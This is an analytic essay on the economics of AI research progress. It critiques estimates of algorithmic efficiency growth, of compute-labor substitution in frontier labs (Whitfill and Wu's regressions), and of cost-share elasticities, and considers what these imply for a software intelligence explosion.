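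The assumption that K is one third of T probably doesn't suit these data, because it comes from accounts in which "training" seems to include a great deal of experimentation, while the database covers the runs that produced actual models. By Epoch AI's split, K would be about 9 times T, which is 27 times as large. In a regression that uses logs, though, multiplying K by 27 in every year changes only the intercept.

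Assuming that the ratio is constant does more harm. If K = T/3, then ln K equals ln T minus a constant, so the two are perfectly correlated within every lab, whatever the labs really did. No regression can separate the effect of research compute from that of training compute. The number of near-frontier experiments, x · K/T, also becomes x/3 in every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this amounts to assuming that one of their two inputs never changed, and warn that their estimate of σ for near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong as a result.

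In Denain and Wu's figures, the ratio of spending on other R&D compute to spending on final training runs varies between companies, from 3.4 to 9.4. The figures cover only one period for each company, so they can't show whether the ratio stays constant over time, as a study of growth would need it to.

Release timing distorts the series further. Take a lab whose research compute triples every year and whose staff grows 2.3-fold. It releases a model in the first year, none in the second, and one trained with ten times as much compute in the third. True research compute is 1, 3 and 9 units, so compute per employee rises by 30% each year. Imputed research compute is 1, 1 and 10 units, so compute per employee seems to fall by 57% and then rise more than fourfold. An economist using the imputed series to estimate how the lab responds to prices would be relying on changes caused by its release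 schedule.

Using the series alongside A would create another problem, because A is also calculated from T. If an outsider overestimates a lab's training compute by a factor of two, the lab's imputed research compute doubles and its measured efficiency halves, because its model seems to have needed twice the compute. Random errors in T therefore make labs with a lot of research compute appear to have achieved little with it.

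### Agents that turn compute into labor

Since 2025, counting people has no longer been enough to measure research labor. According to OpenAI's launch post for the model GPT-5.6, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, the share of the company's research compute used for internal coding rose 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, because it can't have ended above 100%, but OpenAI didn't report the level. It could have risen from 0.01% to 1%, which would hardly matter yet, or from 0.2% to 20%.

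If the agents' compute was taken from experiments, standard data would be misleading about both inputs. For example, a lab might have kept 1,000 researchers and 100 units of research compute throughout, while the agents' share of that compute rose from 0.2 units to 20, leaving 80 for experiments instead of 99.8. Counts of staff and chips would show no change, even though labor had increased and experiment compute had fallen by a fifth. Any change in the pace of progress would then look like a change in θ, or like researchers becoming more productive for no apparent reason.

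Even a small weight on agents would affect the growth of research effort. A 100-fold increase adds 4.6 in natural logs, so if the agents' output elasticity averaged only 0.05 over the six months, they would have added 0.23 to the log of research effort. Staff and experiment compute, each tripling every year, would have added about 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues leave agents out of their calibration, reasoning that the agents' share of spending is probably still low and that their figure for algorithmic progress dates from 2024. Leaving agents out is sensible for a historical estimate, but it means the calibration can't simply be extended to 2026.

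Counting the agents' compute as labor would not work well either, because 100 times the inference may not do 100 times the work. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, merged very-high-effort code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. Cunningham and colleagues cite a figure that Anthropic's engineers merged about 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Neither figure measures research, but both increases are far smaller than 100-fold. A usable labor series would need a conversion rate between agents and people, which would change with every new model.

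### Efficiency as what compute doesn't explain

Algorithmic efficiency (A) is also hard to observe. Economists have the same problem with productivity, so they calculate its growth as the part of output growth that measured inputs don't explain, called the Solow residual. Similarly, AI researchers estimate how capability rises with training compute when algorithms stay the same, and attribute any further improvement to algorithms.

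The most widely used estimate is a threefold gain per year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It covers pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists similar figures. Epoch AI estimates that compute requirements halve every 8 months, or a 2.8-fold gain per year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold, and a study of the prices of open models found about threefold. The 3.5-fold estimate on Cunningham and colleagues' list covers the whole training process.

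In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), written for Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho estimates algorithmic progress at around tenfold a year, well above his earlier figure, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The new estimate includes post-training, the later stage that produces reasoning models. Earlier estimates do not fully capture this stage because labs publish so little about its compute. Ho's figure is a judgment rather than the output of a statistical model, and he says it could change from one day to the next.

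Ho has good reasons for giving such a wide interval. Some studies pick a capability level and track the least compute any model has used to reach it, but so few models reach a given level that one such trend line implied progress of 30,000-fold a year. Others fit a statistical model to all the data at once. Ho did this in one of his papers, assuming that every lab had equally good algorithms at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption alone, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the estimate.

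The choice of output series affects r more than most input errors do. With Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for compute and staff, threefold progress gives an r of about 1.0, and tenfold progress gives 2.0. The ends of Ho's interval give 0.6 and 3.4.

The higher values measure progress more broadly, so they should be paired with a broader measure of inputs. Ho suspects that most of the improvement comes from better data, and much of that work happens outside the labs. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025. Its workers raise A but aren't counted in any lab's headcount. Labs can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. The residual method would count this as a gain of more than thirtyfold, even though the teacher had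 to be trained first.

### Gains that depend on scale

Treating A as a residual also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which the transformer shows can be false. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption by training transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. Ho reports that in the main comparison, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations of training compute, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

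Between these two points, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the transformer's advantage by about 2.6. If this trend continued at larger scales, growing training compute 4- to 5-fold a year would increase the advantage 1.8- to 2-fold a year, even without new ideas. Anyone measuring progress since the LSTM would attribute this increase to research.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gains they studied to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, both of which depend on scale, while the other changes contributed little. Cunningham and colleagues report that Gundlach's team put progress in pretraining at about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier.

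Cunningham and colleagues consider it conclusive that the standard model is wrong. That seems too strong for frontier models, because the experiments used at most 10^18 operations and the frontier estimate is extrapolated from there to 10^23. Ho points out that the dependence on scale might itself change over that range.

An older comparison gives some reason for caution about the LSTM trend. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) uses results from the paper that introduced the transformer to estimate its gain in compute efficiency at 20 to 50 times. The smaller transformer matched or beat a leading translation system with 3.3 × 10^18 operations instead of 7.7 × 10^19, and a larger one needed about a fiftieth of the compute of another rival. Extending the LSTM trend to 10^20 operations would predict a gain of several hundred times. The tasks and rivals were different,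 so this doesn't refute the trend, but it shows how much the estimated gain depends on the comparison.

Sanderson and colleagues call the transformer a compute-dependent advance. Their examples of compute-independent advances include layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady size, and FlashAttention, a faster way of doing one of the transformer's main calculations. To test the distinction, they trained small language models at two sizes. The compute-independent methods together improved the models as much as using up to 3.5 times the compute would have. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones. This fits the theory, but the experiment did not reach a scale at which the compute-dependent methods produced a gain.

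An appendix to Cunningham and colleagues' paper uses two formulas for capability, C, to show why it matters whether the benefits of better algorithms depend on scale. The usual formula is C = A·T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so better algorithms multiply the effect of any amount of compute. The other formula, C = min(A, T)·T, is an extreme case of dependence on scale, in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to make use of them. Suppose A and T both start at 10.

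| | C = A·T | C = min(A, T)·T |
|---|---|---|
| Start: A = 10, T = 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Both grow: A = 100, T = 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Only compute grows: A = 10, T = 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Only algorithms improve: A = 100, T = 10 | 1,000 | 100 |

The formulas give different results only in the last row, where a tenfold improvement in algorithms achieves nothing under the second formula. That row also describes a software intelligence explosion, while AI's history resembles the second row. The residual C/T is misleading here too, because under the second formula it equals T whenever algorithms are ahead of compute. Anyone using it to track efficiency would then be tracking the size of training runs.

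### Growing compute as a confounder

Chan and colleagues conclude that existing estimates of r are biased upward because they come from years in which training compute grew quickly, and some of the measured efficiency gains may have depended on that growth. With fixed or slowly growing compute, r would be lower.

To get a sense of the size of the bias, suppose that measured efficiency rises by κ% whenever training compute rises by 1%, with no new algorithms. Progress at a fixed scale is then g_A − κ · g_T, where g_T is the growth rate of training compute, and the corrected return is

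r = (g_A − κ · g_T) / g_F

Training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, so g_T is 1.5. A κ of only 0.1 lowers Ho and Whitfill's central r from 0.96 to 0.83. The LSTM comparison implies a κ of about 0.42, which would lower r to 0.41. That value of r is probably too low, because it applies the trend for one design change to all progress, but nobody has a good estimate of κ at the frontier.

Cunningham and colleagues counter that labs may have found mostly large-scale methods because they expected to have more compute each year and searched for methods that would exploit it. A lab with fixed compute would have had little reason to look for algorithms that need huge training runs, and no way to check that they worked. It might instead have looked for ways to get more out of small runs, as academic groups do to some extent today. The correction for κ would then be too large, because it assumes that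 researchers with fixed compute would keep looking for the same kinds of methods.

This is plausible but hard to test, because the methods that Gundlach and colleagues examined came from a field that was scaling up the whole time. The small contribution of scale-independent methods could mean that few exist or that few people looked for them. Ho mentions that capabilities kept improving in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which favors the second, more optimistic reading. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

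## Estimating substitution from wages and compute prices

Estimates of algorithmic progress disagree widely, so a method that doesn't need them is attractive. Labs choose how much compute to use per researcher, and these choices should respond to prices. If labs use far more compute per researcher when chips get much cheaper relative to salaries, the two inputs are probably easy to substitute. If the mix hardly changes, labs probably need compute and researchers in nearly fixed proportions. Whitfill and Wu used this method to estimate σ from data on four leading labs. Theirs seems to be the only direct attempt for frontier AI research.

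Earlier discussions had to use estimates from other industries. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes a post in which Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate for AI research and instead used one that Oberfield and Raval had published for manufacturing in 2014. It isn't clear how well an estimate based on factory machinery applies to experiments on GPUs.

### What a cost-minimizing lab would buy

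A lab makes several decisions at once, including how much compute to use for training and for serving users. Whitfill and Wu set these aside and assume only that, whatever amount of research effort the lab wants, it buys that effort as cheaply as possible. Let w be the yearly cost of a researcher and p the price of a unit of compute. The lab then minimizes

w · L + p · K, subject to F(K, L) reaching the chosen level

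At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on compute adds as much research effort as the last dollar spent on labor. If it didn't, the lab could move a dollar from one to the other and get more effort for the same money. For the CES function, this condition is

γ/(1−γ) · (K/L)^(−1/σ) = p/w

Solving for K/L and taking logarithms gives an equation that a regression can fit:

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(γ/(1−γ)) + σ · ln(w/p)

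The first term on the right is a constant, and the slope on the relative wage w/p is σ.

Algorithmic efficiency does not appear in this equation. The parameters θ, λ and β determine how quickly research effort turns into progress, but they don't affect the cheapest way to produce a given amount of effort. Anything that makes both inputs more productive in the same proportion also drops out, which removes part of the problem Marschak and Andrews raised.

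In exchange, the method relies entirely on labs minimizing costs at the prices an outsider can observe. It is also still exposed to changes in how useful compute is relative to researchers. With B_K and B_L as the usefulness of each input, as before, the full equation is

ln(K/L) = constant + σ · ln(w/p) + (σ−1) · ln(B_K/B_L)

If nothing restricts the last term, the impossibility theorem applies and any value of σ can fit the data. The simplest version of the method leaves the term out.

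### Four labs over eleven years

Whitfill and Wu's data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. These ranges add up to 25 annual observations, though the regressions use 27. Headcounts come from PitchBook, and research compute is one third of the training compute of each lab's released models.

The best wage data come from company accounts. For 13 of the observations, Whitfill and Wu divided total spending on staff by headcount, using financial statements from DeepMind for 2014–2023 and from OpenAI for 2016–2018, when it was a nonprofit. For the rest, they looked up the salaries of level III research staff in job postings, news reports and salary websites such as Glassdoor and levels.fyi, and assumed that salary makes up 40% of total pay. The wage series for OpenAI therefore switches from the average cost of all staff to the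 estimated pay of one grade of researcher.

Whitfill and Wu take the price of compute from Epoch AI's data on what cloud providers charge to rent GPUs, matching each lab to its provider (Microsoft Azure for OpenAI, for example). They divide the hourly price by the number of operations the chip can perform in an hour, so a faster chip at the same rent counts as cheaper compute. They have to guess which chips each lab used in each year, such as Nvidia's A100 for OpenAI in 2022 and the H100 in 2024. Labs also buy many of their chips, and the cost of owning one should be close to the rent in a competitive market. Nvidia's dominance makes this market far from competitive, but they cite an Epoch AI paper that found fairly similar prices whether calculated from renting or owning.

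### Near-frontier experiments as the input

This equation, called the "compute version" here, is Whitfill and Wu's baseline. It implies that the best ratio of compute to researchers doesn't depend on how large frontier models are, which would be wrong if only near-frontier experiments were informative.

Their second version therefore replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, E = x · K/T. Each of these experiments uses T/x units of compute and costs p · T/x. Putting the new quantity and the new price into the same equation gives

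ln(E/L) = constant + σ · ln(w · x/(p · T))

The only thing left to do is write E in terms of K and T and collect terms:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ · ln(w/p) + (1−σ) · ln T

As long as x doesn't change, its value is part of the constant and doesn't need to be known. The near-frontier version then differs from the compute version only by including ln T as a control. It is the special case of the full equation where compute becomes less useful in exact proportion to the growth of training runs. Whitfill and Wu estimate both versions with a separate constant for each lab, so permanent differences between labs don't affect σ.

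### One control variable, opposite conclusions

The compute version gives σ = 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes. The near-frontier version gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, more researchers would add nothing without more experiments.

Each estimate has two standard errors. The first allows for errors that persist within a lab from year to year, and is 0.34 for the compute version and 0.18 for the near-frontier version. The second is 0.66 and 0.42, respectively, and comes from simulations that also add random noise to the data, scaled to Whitfill and Wu's uncertainty about each variable.

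A simplified example shows why the two versions give different results. Suppose that over some period wages stay the same, the price of compute falls to a quarter of its initial level, staff doubles, and training compute grows 32-fold. Research compute also grows 32-fold, because Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute.

| | Compute as the input | Near-frontier experiments as the input |
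|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | ÷ 4 | × 8 |
| Quantity per researcher | × 16 | ÷ 2 |
| Spending relative to labor | × 4 | × 4 |
| Implied σ | 2 | 0.33 |

Both columns cover the same spending, but one uses the price of a unit of compute and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. The price of compute fell while its share of the lab's budget rose, which happens when a firm readily replaces labor with the cheaper input. The price of a near-frontier experiment rose because training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. The share of the budget spent on experiments rose too, which happens when labor is a poor replacement for experiments.

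Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different samples and data. The brackets show the two standard errors in the same order as above.

| | Compute version | Near-frontier version |
|---|---|---|
| Main result (27 observations) | 2.58 (0.34; 0.66) | −0.10 (0.18; 0.42) |
| From 2020 on (16) | 1.49 (0.67; 0.63) | −0.77 (0.46; 0.57) |
| Without 2024 (23) | 2.64 (0.45; 0.45) | −0.13 (0.13; 0.42) |
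| DeepMind only (11) | 2.30 (0.56; 0.81) | −0.01 (0.28; 0.42) |
| Adjusted compute price (27) | 0.89 (0.10; 0.12) | −0.13 (0.12; 0.16) |

The estimates change little when 2024, when AI may already have been helping with research, is left out, or when only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, is used. The paper describes the results of all the checks as qualitatively similar, which is fair for the near-frontier version but not for the compute version. In the compute version, the estimate from 2020 on is less than one standard error above 1, so the recent data alone don't establish that the inputs are substitutes. With the adjusted compute price, the estimate is below 1.

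### Training compute on both sides

The stability of the near-frontier estimate is less reassuring than it looks, because of how Whitfill and Wu constructed research compute. The following derivation is not in their paper, but it needs only their assumption that K = T/3. Write the near-frontier regression with b for the coefficient on the relative wage and c for the coefficient on training compute:

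ln(K/L) = a + b · ln(w/p) + c · ln T

Since ln K is ln T − ln 3, the left side is ln T − ln 3 − ln L. Moving everything except ln L to the right gives

ln L = −(a + ln 3) − b · ln(w/p) + (1−c) · ln T

These are the same regression, because ordinary least squares gives the same b and the same errors whichever way we write it. Research compute drops out, and the estimate of σ is minus the effect of the relative wage on headcount, holding training compute fixed. A σ of −0.10 means that when the relative wage was 1% higher, labs had about 0.1% more staff than we would predict from their training compute.

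Suppose a lab's headcount depends on how much money it has raised, which training compute tracks closely, and managers ignore the price of chips when they hire. The relative wage then has no effect on headcount at a given T, so the regression gives a σ of about zero. An economist would read this as evidence that researchers and experiments are perfect complements, even though the lab's hiring provides no evidence about how well one can substitute for the other. If training compute tracks the lab's size only roughly, the regression will attribute some of the remaining growth in staff to the relative wage, since both have risen over time. That would push the estimate below zero. Four of the five estimates in the table are below −0.05.

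The R² of 0.98 is also partly a result of how the regression is set up. Training compute varies far more than headcount, so most of the variation in the left-hand side comes from ln T, which is also on the right. If the left-hand side varies three times as much as ln L does, the same errors that give an R² of 0.98 would give only about 0.84 in a regression with headcount as the dependent variable.

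In the near-frontier model, c should equal 1−σ, so the coefficient on training compute in the headcount equation should be σ. If σ were zero, headcount would not respond to training compute or prices, and a cost-minimizing lab that ran a constant number of near-frontier experiments would keep its headcount constant. But Cunningham and colleagues report that, in Whitfill and Wu's data, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024.

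With b at −0.10, relative prices explain almost none of that growth, so training compute must explain it. If staff grows 2.3-fold a year and training compute 4.5-fold, the coefficient on training compute has to be about 0.5. The regression would then give two estimates of the same σ, −0.10 and roughly 0.5. Both are below 1, so the inputs would be complements either way. But at σ = 0 extra researchers are useless without more experiments, while at 0.5 a lab with equally weighted inputs could still nearly double its research effort by adding only researchers.

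The compute version has a milder form of the same problem. Its left side is training compute per employee minus a constant, so it measures research compute only if the ratio of K to T stayed the same. One critic calculated that the method gives OpenAI about $30 million worth of research compute for 2023 and 2024, but the company reportedly spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. Whitfill replied that this kind of error doesn't bias σ as long as its size is unrelated to w/p, but that it should make people more uncertain about the estimates. That condition is hard to meet because w/p rose over the whole period, so any steady drift in the ratio of research to training compute would be related to w/p.

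### Everything moves with time

The simulated standard errors don't cover this kind of drift, because the simulation adds independent noise to each variable. The clustered standard errors need many clusters to be reliable, and there are only four labs, two of which have two or three years of data. A common rough correction uses a multiplier of 3.18 for a 95% interval instead of the usual 1.96. Applying it to the simulated standard errors gives intervals of 0.5 to 4.7 for the compute version and −1.4 to 1.2 for the near-frontier version, both of which include 1.

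A wider interval doesn't correct bias, and the main source of bias is that nearly everything in the data has a trend. Chips got cheaper, training runs got larger and labs hired more people. Economists usually deal with shared trends by adding a separate constant for each year, which removes whatever affected all labs equally and leaves only differences between labs in the same year. Whitfill and Wu don't do this, and they hardly could with their data. Four constants for labs, ten for years and one or two slopes would use up more than half of the 27 observations. DeepMind is also the only lab in the data for the earliest years, so those years would contribute nothing. Labs rent similar chips at similar prices, so the remaining differences would come mostly from wages, which are partly guesswork.

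Without year effects, σ depends on what else changed along with relative prices. Suppose for simplicity that all the series follow smooth trends, and let m be the growth rate of B_K/B_L divided by the growth rate of w/p. The full equation then says that the measured slope of 2.58 equals σ + (σ−1) · m, so

σ = (2.58 + m)/(1 + m)

If the usefulness of compute relative to researchers didn't change, m is 0 and σ is 2.58. If it rose, σ is between 1 and 2.58. For σ to be between 0 and 1, m must be below −2.58, which means compute must have lost usefulness relative to researchers more than 2.58 times as fast as it got cheaper relative to wages. If m is between −2.58 and −1, the formula gives a negative σ, which is impossible for a cost-minimizing lab.

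The near-frontier version assumes a loss of usefulness in full proportion to T, which puts m below −2.58 whenever headcount is growing. If useful experiments have to grow only half as fast as frontier training runs, in logs, m could easily fall in the impossible range. The finding of complements therefore depends on experiments growing at very nearly the same rate as models, which is a stronger assumption than that experiments get bigger as models do.

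### When better algorithms make compute cheaper

Algorithmic efficiency could push m in the other direction, since better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. Whitfill accepted this objection to the compute version and said that version had understated how quickly compute was getting cheaper. He assumed that A doubles every eight months, adjusted the relative price accordingly, and got a σ of 0.89 with a standard error of 0.10. This appears to be the same estimate as the one with an adjusted compute price in the paper's appendix.

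This result seems to contradict the formula above, under which an improvement in the usefulness of compute can't bring σ below 1. This is probably because the adjustment is incomplete. If better algorithms double what a chip can do, the lab pays half as much for each effective unit of compute, but it also has twice as many effective units. The left side of the regression should therefore be ln(A·K/L), but Whitfill's revised equation seems to keep ln(K/L).

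We can estimate how much this matters. If all the series followed smooth trends, his two estimates imply that w/p rose by about 0.55 a year in logs, or 1.7-fold. An eight-month doubling time for A adds 1.04 a year, so m is about 1.9 and σ is about 1.5. The spending shares also imply that σ is above 1, without using any of these numbers. Better algorithms don't change how much money is spent on compute, and in the compute version, compute's share of research spending rose while its price fell. If the effective price fell even faster than the rent, the inputs must still be substitutes.

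This affects only the compute version, because A cancels out of the number of near-frontier experiments.

### Prices that labs didn't pay

A cloud provider's list price may be a poor measure of what compute cost a lab. During a shortage, a lab may be unable to buy as many chips as it wants at the market price. It then uses less compute per researcher than the equation predicts, and if the shortage comes when chips are cheapest, the estimate of σ will be too low. Partnerships can have the opposite effect, since their terms needn't match market prices. Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, for example, was part of a deal that also supplied computing power.

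Salaries have similar problems. A lab that doubles its staff every year has to find, train and manage the new people, so the true cost of another researcher is higher than the wage. If these costs rose during the hiring boom, labs had more reason to replace people with compute than the wage data show, and the compute version's estimate of σ would be too high. Stock makes this worse, because OpenAI and Anthropic pay much of their compensation in shares whose value has risen enormously, so salary is unlikely to have stayed at 40% of the total.

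Whitfill agreed that costs may not rise in proportion to the amount bought, because of hiring costs and bulk discounts on chips, and that this would bias σ. He thought hiring costs might matter mainly in 2021–2024 and suggested controlling for the previous year's staff. This control would deal with slow hiring, but with only four labs, it would also remove some of the little variation in the data.

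Wages and compute per researcher may also rise together without one causing the other. If researchers got better at using large amounts of compute, for example, labs would give them more of it and compete harder to hire them. To address this, Whitfill and Wu used local wages for skilled workers, adjusted for exchange rates, as an instrument, meaning a variable that should affect a lab's mix of inputs only through the price of labor. They still state in the main text that they omit these results, but they report them in an appendix. The estimate of σ is 2.77 (standard error 0.31) in the compute version and 0.13 (standard error 0.38) in the near-frontier version.

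The instrument barely changes the estimates, but this doesn't settle whether they are right. Most of the movement in w/p came from cheaper chips, which have nothing to do with local salaries. If local wages predict w/p well, it is probably because both rose over time, in which case the instrument has the same trend problem as the original data. The first-stage F-statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, is 125 for the compute version but drops to 9.9 once the regression includes training compute, just below the conventional minimum of 10. The AI boom may itself have raised local wages in San Francisco, in which case the instrument isn't independent of what the labs were doing.

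Even with perfect prices, the estimate would describe only the kind of labor that labs could buy. Whitfill has acknowledged that the model doesn't distinguish labor by skill or speed, so labor grows only by adding identical researchers who work in parallel. Labs can't hire someone who thinks a hundred times as fast, but an AI system might think that fast, and speed or better judgment could replace experiments in a way that a larger team can't. Whitfill also accepts that σ may not be constant. If it falls as labor becomes abundant, progress could accelerate for a while after automation and then fizzle out once σ drops below 1.

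### Which version to believe

Whitfill and Wu first published the analysis in a forum post, where they said they would choose the near-frontier version if they had to pick one. They reasoned that if the compute version were right, training compute would be irrelevant and adding it to the regression shouldn't change the coefficient on relative wages, but adding it changed the coefficient drastically. They concluded that compute could be a major bottleneck, though they didn't shift their views by a huge amount, and they conceded in a footnote that the logic was far from airtight. If both versions are wrong, adding a control can make an estimate worse.

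The way they constructed research compute weakens the argument further. When Epoch AI's database overstates a lab's training compute, the error raises ln T on the right side of the equation and the imputed ln(K/L) on the left by the same amount. Training compute would then get a positive coefficient even if it didn't belong in the equation. Because training compute rises over time along with w/p, its coefficient would also pick up some of the effect of relative wages. The coefficient on wages could therefore fall substantially even if the compute version were correct.

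Whitfill and Wu are more neutral in the paper. They repeat the argument about the control, but they also note that the compute version has relatively better data, and say that it is not obvious which version is right. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites their paper for the point that experimental compute could be a strong complement to research labor and so could hold back AI progress. Whitfill and Wu's paper supports this possibility about as well as it supports the opposite one.

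The idea behind the near-frontier version is more plausible than its estimate. Labs surely need larger experiments as their models grow, at least for some questions, and the compute version ignores this. But the data can't show how much larger, because the number of near-frontier experiments is constant throughout. Cunningham and eight coauthors, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive in September 2026. They cited the quality of the data and said nobody knows whether research needs more experiment compute as training runs grow.

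## Reading each input's contribution from spending shares

Spending data may show how much compute and labor each contribute at today's mix, even if they can't settle how easily one replaces the other. Suppose a lab spends $60 million a year on experiment compute and $40 million on researchers. Then 1% more compute costs $600,000 and 1% more labor costs $400,000. If the lab has divided its budget well, an extra dollar adds the same amount of research effort whether it goes to compute or labor, so 1% more compute adds 1.5 times as much effort as 1% more labor. The two elasticities add up to 1, so they are 0.6 and 0.4, the same as the spending shares.

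### Why the shares equal the elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues prove this for any number of inputs. With two, the lab minimizes p · K + w · L for a given level of research effort, F(K, L). At the cheapest mix,

p = μ · ∂F/∂K and w = μ · ∂F/∂L

where μ is the cost of one more unit of effort. Multiplying each equation by the quantity of its input and adding the two gives total spending:

p · K + w · L = μ · (K · ∂F/∂K + L · ∂F/∂L)

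The second step uses constant returns to scale, which mean that F(tK, tL) = t · F(K, L) for any t. Differentiating both sides with respect to t and setting t = 1 gives Euler's theorem, K · ∂F/∂K + L · ∂F/∂L = F. Total spending is therefore μ · F, and compute's cost share, S_K, is

S_K = p · K / (p · K + w · L) = (∂F/∂K) · K/F = ε_K

The result holds for any smooth production function with constant returns, not just the CES.

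A regression can separate the contributions of compute and labor only if the two sometimes vary independently, which they have hardly done in AI. The share method doesn't need such variation. It uses one year's accounts and assumes that the lab's managers have already weighed another chip against another researcher. It doesn't require an estimate of A either. The result is also the same whether the input is raw compute or near-frontier experiments, the choice that determined Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ. The lab spends the same money either way, and with training runs of a given size, 1% more compute allows 1% more experiments.

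All the information therefore comes from the managers, who have their own identification problem because they know which projects are waiting for chips but have never run the same lab with half the staff. Cunningham and colleagues say that if labs don't minimize costs, the shares still reflect what labs believe about each input's value. They call this a bound but don't show whether the true elasticity is above or below the share.

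### OpenAI's budget for 2024

The most widely used figure for compute's share of spending comes from OpenAI's leaked 2024 accounts, which list $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries. TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI’s Wild Financial Position* also gives the salary figure. Compute's share is therefore 1/1.7, or 0.59.

Ho and Whitfill use 0.59 as the low end of their range. For the high end, they count only research staff, add the value of employees' equity and include a broader set of research costs, which gives about 0.75. Their central value, 0.67, is the average of the two.

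These adjustments partly offset each other, so the range understates the uncertainty. In the table below, the compute figures come from the three earlier readings of OpenAI's accounts. For illustration, one outer column assumes that researchers receive half of all salaries, and the other assumes that stock doubles the cost of staff.

| Research compute | Staff cost $350 million | $700 million | $1.4 billion |
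|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, as reported | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| $2 billion, counted when incurred | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| $4.5 billion, all but final runs | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

Other accounts give values near the middle. TechSpot reports that OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024. If $4.5 billion of that went to compute other than final training runs, and the rest, excluding those runs, went to labor, compute's share was 0.62. China Innovation Watch reports that Zhipu, the Chinese company behind Z.ai, spent about 70% of its R&D money on computing power. Excluding the 12.3% of R&D compute that Denain and Wu attribute to Z.ai's final runs gives a share of 0.67. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Cottier and colleagues' (2024) estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models.

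These figures agree, which is mildly reassuring, but they don't measure quite the same thing. Treating all other R&D spending as labor probably makes compute's share too low, since some of that money buys data. The OpenAI figures also cover only one company in one year.

### Dividing the return by three

In the Cobb-Douglas case, the return to labor alone is ε_L · r. With a compute share of two thirds, ε_L is one third, so Ho and Whitfill divide all their estimates of r by three. Every central estimate then falls below 1, including the ones from published papers that had been above 1. With their growth rates for OpenAI, the return to labor alone is 0.40 if compute's share is 0.59 and 0.23 if the share is 0.75.

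For the return to labor to exceed 1, compute's share must be below

(g_A − g_L) / (g_A − g_L + g_K)

which gives the threshold of 0.16 found earlier. Every value in the table is far above that, so the verdict against an explosion does not depend on how one reads OpenAI's accounts. It does depend on how fast algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold would rise to 0.53, and the table has a value on the other side of it. Much of that faster progress may come from purchased data, however, in which case the inputs should include data too.

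### When every input triples

Cunningham and colleagues use the same theorem to measure growth in research effort. They separate research inference compute from human labor, which gives three inputs:

g_F = S_people · g_people + S_experiments · g_experiments + S_agents · g_agents

When agents are left out and staff and experiment compute both triple each year, this weighted average is ln 3 whatever the shares are. That is how they get a return to research of ln 3/ln 3 = 1.

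Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* suggests that the inputs no longer grow at equal rates. It estimates that Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use of its models rose almost fivefold, from at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 to at least $5.93 billion a year later. If experiment compute grew that fast while staff and efficiency each tripled, r would be 0.77 with a compute share of two thirds and 0.85 with a share of 0.4. The spending category is too broad for either number to be a serious estimate, but r now depends on the compute share.

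Cunningham and colleagues also suggest calculating g_F by subtracting the growth in input prices from the growth in total R&D spending. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's R&D spending rose to $19.18 billion in 2025, 2.5 times the 2024 figure. If the price of compute fell by 30% and pay rose by 10%, research effort grew 3.0-fold with a compute share of 0.67, but only 2.4-fold with a share of 0.2. This method therefore still needs spending shares to weight the price index, and Cunningham and colleagues know of no ready-made index that suits AI research.

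### When experiment compute stops growing

If experiment compute stays fixed, its term in the average is zero, so research effort grows only by labor's share times labor's growth. The next table shows how fast labor would have to grow for algorithmic efficiency to keep tripling each year, assuming r = 1 and a Cobb-Douglas function.

| Labor's share | Compute also triples | Compute is fixed |
|---|---|---|
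| 0.50 | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| 0.33 | 3-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.25 | 3-fold | 81-fold |
| 0.10 | 3-fold | 59,000-fold |

The historical record resembles the middle column, in which every row is the same. A software intelligence explosion would resemble the last one.

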